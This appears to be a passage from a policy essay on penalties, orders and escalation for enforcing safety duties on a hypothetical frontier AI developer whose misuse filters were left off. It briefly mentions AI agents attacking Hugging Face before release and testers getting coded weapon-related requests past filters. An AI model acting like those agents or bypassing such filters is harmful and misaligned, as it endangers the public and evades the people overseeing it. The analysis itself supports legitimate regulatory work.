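The table assumes that D's refusal is a breach. In the three states, it would be a breach only if D had broken its own framework or misled the public. A single $1 million penalty would not deter D even if punishment were certain. At the European maximum, the expected penalty would exceed D's gain as long as the chance of punishment was above one in twelve.

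American legislators considered larger sums and rejected them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster reports that New York's amendment cut the state's limits from $10 million and $30 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model, with limits of 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If D had spent $500 million on computing, its first penalty could have reached $50 million. That equals D's gain, so it would deter D only if punishment were certain.

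The American caps apply to each violation, but the penalty clauses contain no rule for counting violations. D's logs contain about 200 entries in which staff left filters off. If D's framework promised to screen every request, California could claim $1 million for one continuing failure or $200 million for 200 separate ones. In New York or Illinois, the penalty for 200 violations could reach $598 million if a court accepted that every entry after the first was a later violation.

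Courts sometimes count this way. California's unfair competition law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows only $2,500 per violation. But in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. Refusing the $30 million improvement was one decision, so a court would find it much harder to count it as many violations.

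The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. If it fined D a quarter of the maximum, D's average loss would be $30 million, and the refusal would still have been profitable.

### What the formula leaves out

A penalty based on gain can be too small for a dangerous breach. D might have saved $200,000 by not installing an alarm that would have caught the switched-off filters. At p = 0.2, the formula gives a penalty of just over $1 million, even though some customers had no screening at all. A regulator should therefore treat G/p as a minimum and add to it when the danger was great or staff had ignored a warning.

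Some companies cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such companies have too little reason to take care, because they ignore any loss beyond their own assets. Suppose the improvement would cut the chance of an attack that causes $200 billion in harm by 0.05 percentage points. This reduction is worth $100 million to society. But if D is worth $40 billion, it can lose no more than that, so the reduction is worth only $20 million to D, less than the $50 million it gains by refusing.

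D could pay $250 million now but not $200 billion later, which is a strong reason to penalise weak controls before anyone is hurt. A start-up with $100 million could pay neither, so a regulator would have to limit what it may release or require it to carry insurance instead.

The formula assumes that D can be certain of avoiding punishment by taking care, but under a broad, vague duty a careful company may still be punished. Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out the consequences in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). A company may take more care than the law intends if extra care makes punishment much less likely, or too little if the standard is so unclear that extra care hardly changes the odds.

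D could make both errors. Suppose the improved filter would cut D's chance of punishment from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, not to zero. The penalty then has to exceed $50 million divided by 0.15, or about $333 million. If the standard is vaguer and the filter cuts the chance only to 15 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion, which is above the European maximum. But if the penalty were $600 million, D would also pay $10 million for a useless report that made punishment two percentage points less likely, because the report would save it $12 million in penalties on average. Larger fines cannot correct both errors, but guidance on what officials expect can, as long as it keeps up with the technology.

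### Rewarding a company that reports itself

High penalties give developers a reason to hide what they find. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes that a company that confesses should pay slightly less than the penalty it would face on average if it kept quiet. The company then prefers to confess, the regulator saves the cost of an investigation, and the incentive to obey the law is almost unchanged.

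If the penalty is $300 million and p is 0.2, silence costs D $60 million on average. Reducing the penalty to $55 million for a company that confesses, a discount of 82 per cent, would persuade D to come forward and still leave it paying more than the $50 million it gained. The FCA normally takes 30 per cent off a fine when a firm settles early, as Starling did, but the same discount for confessing would leave D paying $210 million, so it would keep quiet.

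The scheme works badly for faults that officials are unlikely to find. If D thinks its chance of punishment is 5 per cent, its expected penalty for staying silent is only $15 million. A discount large enough to make D confess would let it keep most of its gain. Surprise tests and whistleblower protection make self-reporting more effective by raising the chance of discovery. The regulator should also refuse the discount once it has asked about the control. Otherwise, D could wait to see whether the regulator investigates before reporting.

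### Orders that repair the control

A private warning is the quickest tool and suits a first, honest lapse that a company can easily repair. D loses no customers, and its engineers stay willing to talk. But evidence from American water pollution suggests that warnings alone do little. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), studied pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The mills regularly measured and reported their discharges, so each knew that the regulator would see a violation, whereas D can't be sure that the regulator would see a weakness in its filter.

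When a warning fails, or the fault is too serious for one, the regulator can order a repair by a fixed date. The order has to specify the repair, as the FTC learned from *LabMD*. Such an order also makes the next case easier, because officials who could not prove that D's filter was inadequate would only have to prove that D missed the date. Under European law, the Commission can similarly fine a provider for failing to carry out a measure it has requested. A charge that continues until the company finishes the repair, like the extra capital that Commonwealth Bank had to hold, gives managers a reason to hurry.

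If officials do not know how far a problem extends, they can order an independent review at the company's expense. British financial regulators can require a firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person", and can choose the reviewer. At D, a reviewer could find out whether staff had switched off other controls too. But a review takes months, and D could use it to justify postponing repairs it already knows are necessary.

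*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months when appointing experts to evaluate a model. The experts may get the same access as the provider's employees, and the Commission can make the provider turn off logging that would record what they look at.

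Limits suit a product that is safe for some users or uses but not for others. A regulator could restrict D's advanced biology functions to laboratories whose identity D has checked, or bar agents from running unsupervised for more than an hour. These limits should also cover a developer's internal use, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released all the models involved.

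A stop order is for a danger that cannot wait for a repair. Under Britain's 1974 workplace safety law, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious injury can prohibit it at once, before any court has found a breach. The European Commission gained a similar power in August 2026, when its procedural rules took effect. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of a breach (one that the evidence supports at first sight). D might argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power through procedural rules, because the Act refers to requesting providers to withdraw a model.

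Timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Once people have copied them, no order can get them back, so a regulator that wants to stop such a release has to act beforehand.

### Making an executive answerable

Shareholders bear the loss when a company is fined, while the executive who chose to release a system early may already have collected a bonus. Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, is meant to hold individual managers accountable. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

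Parliament originally intended to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped that requirement before it took effect. The regulator therefore has to prove that a manager failed to take them.

Regulators have rarely won penalties. In the regime's first five years, the FCA opened dozens of investigations into senior managers, but only one ended in a fine. In 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A later case, closer to D's, involved the British bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank's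 main supplier was ready.

A small number of fines does not prove that the regime has failed, because the threat of penalties may change behaviour before anyone breaks a rule. About 95 per cent of the firms that the PRA surveyed for its 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and nobody knows how their managers would have behaved without the regime.

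An AI law that copied the regime should place the duty on the executive who decides whether to release a model. If the duty fell on a head of safety who can only advise, the company could blame that person, and the executive who made the decision would face no penalty. That arrangement could also discourage capable people from taking the safety job. A fine of £81,620 would do little to deter an executive with a $2 million bonus for launching on time, but the threat of a ban from senior posts at any frontier developer would be a strong deterrent.

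### When to escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known answer to how a regulator should choose among its tools. They arrange the tools in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its removal. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up a level if the company does not cooperate, and moves back down if the company then puts things right.

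Persuasion takes few resources, and punishing a company that was willing to cooperate may make it resentful and secretive. But an unwilling company listens to persuasion only if it believes the regulator can and will do something worse. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expect regulators with severe powers to rarely use them. The pyramid also needs its middle levels. If the only choices are a trivial fine and closing the company, managers know the regulator will not close the company over a moderate fault, and the trivial fine does not worry them.

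The American frontier AI laws provide few levels of enforcement. California's attorney general could not order OpenAI to repair its test environment and had to go to court, so any order to change the company's practices will have to come from a judge. The office served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued nearly seven weeks later.

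The theory also fits frontier AI poorly, because it assumes that a regulator can tolerate a few failures. If D's filter has a hole that would let somebody build a weapon, starting at the base of the pyramid could be disastrous. The regulator should choose its starting level according to the danger, then move up or down according to how well D cooperates.

There is little evidence that regulators follow the model or that it works as intended. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested it on Australia's competition regulator in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They found few signs that officials matched their response to a company's behaviour in this way, and only slight evidence that companies behaved better when officials did.

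### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a critical account of its own work. *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by vice chair Michael Barr, found that the bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

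In 2021 supervisors found basic weaknesses in how the bank prepared for large withdrawals. In August 2022 they lowered its rating for governance and controls, and staff began drafting an agreement that would commit it to fixing the problems. The agreement was still unfinished when the bank failed more than seven months later. The review attributes the delay partly to a change in supervisory policy, which led staff to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions and to worry about burdening banks.

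The Federal Reserve wrote this after the bank had failed, and a bank with 31 warnings might have survived if interest rates had not risen so fast. The comparison with similar banks is more persuasive because it does not depend on hindsight. The number of warnings may have been part of the problem. Interest rate risk caused much of the damage, but supervisors did not issue a formal finding about the bank's handling of it until November 2022.

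An automatic trigger would not necessarily have helped. American law already requires supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above them because accounting rules let it exclude large unrealised losses on its bonds. A trigger based on the percentage of requests that D's filter blocks could fail for the same reason. A missed repair deadline is a better trigger, provided somebody outside D checks the repair, because D cannot then meet the deadline by choosing a flattering measure.

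### Appeals and the cost of stopping a safe product

Officials will sometimes be wrong. In 2013 a British inspector visited a Chevron platform in the North Sea, decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and issued a notice prohibiting their use. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a tribunal could consider the test results and cancel the notice, even though the inspector could not have seen them when he issued it.

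That rule would suit AI well, because the best evidence about a model often arrives after an official has had to decide. British law also sensibly suspends an order to make an improvement while an appeal is pending, but keeps a prohibition in force unless the tribunal lifts it. D could delay buying the $30 million improvement by appealing, but it could not keep selling a model that an official had found dangerous.

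The European Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to its file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the documents without redactions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the risk of an increase discourages weak appeals. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, although steps in the investigation can restart that period. One gap is that the rules set no expiry date for urgent interim measures, so a provider could lose months of sales because of an initial assessment.

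How sure an official should be before stopping a model depends on the expected losses from halting a sound model and from leaving a flawed one on sale. Suppose a month's halt would cost D and its customers $40 million. If the suspected flaw is real, a month on sale adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 20 per cent. A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would let the sale continue when that chance was between 20 and 50 per cent, even though a halt would have the lower expected loss.

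The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the attack would do $10 billion of damage, the average loss is $20 million and the halt is never worth its cost. Even when weak evidence justifies a halt, it should be short, because every further month costs another $40 million while better tests become possible. A stop order could lapse after 30 days unless the regulator produced new evidence. Limiting only the dangerous functions would often be better still, since a hospital that uses D's model to summarise patient records gains nothing from losing it over a flaw in the biology filter.

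### An escalation plan for Developer D

The plan below applies these points to the reviewer's findings about D. It assumes a law that imposes a duty of reasonable care and gives officials all the powers mentioned in the plan. In California, officials would have to go to court to impose any of these steps.

| Day | What officials do | What D has to show | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order D to switch every customer's filter back on within 48 hours and install an alarm within 14 days | A random sample of 300 new log entries on day 30, with no filter left off | An independent review of all D's controls, at D's cost, and a daily penalty |
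| 1 | Limit the advanced biology functions to 200 checked laboratories | That outside testers can no longer get a coded request past all three controls | The limit stays |
| 30 | Ask D to install the $30 million improvement, or something as strong, within 60 days | That a fresh team, working for 30 days, finds no way past the new filter | On day 120, a binding order that names the improvement and bars D from releasing a more capable model until it complies |
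| 150 | Check compliance with the order, if there is one | That the improved filter is running for every customer | A penalty above $250 million and an inquiry into the executive responsible |
| Any | Stop all sales for 30 days if an outsider obtains material help with a weapon and D cannot block the method within 24 hours, or if D misleads officials about such a danger | That it has closed the gap, or that officials were mistaken | Officials may renew the order once they have new evidence |

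Officials skip the private warning for the switched-off filters because D's engineer had already warned the company. They can also seek a penalty for that breach immediately, since the log and the email prove it. D saved little, so the amount should reflect the danger to the public and the ignored warning rather than that saving. If D had reported the problem before anyone asked, it should pay a small fraction of that sum.

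The $30 million improvement goes through a slower process because the evidence is less certain. D may have a better idea than its engineers' original one, and the request allows D to propose it. If the dispute reaches a tribunal, D can present any test it has run since the order.

Officials lift each restriction as soon as D passes the test for it, which gives D a reason to finish early. They also make one official responsible for each date in the plan. If D misses a date and that official decides not to take the next step, the official records the reason the same day, and someone outside the team reviews it within a week.
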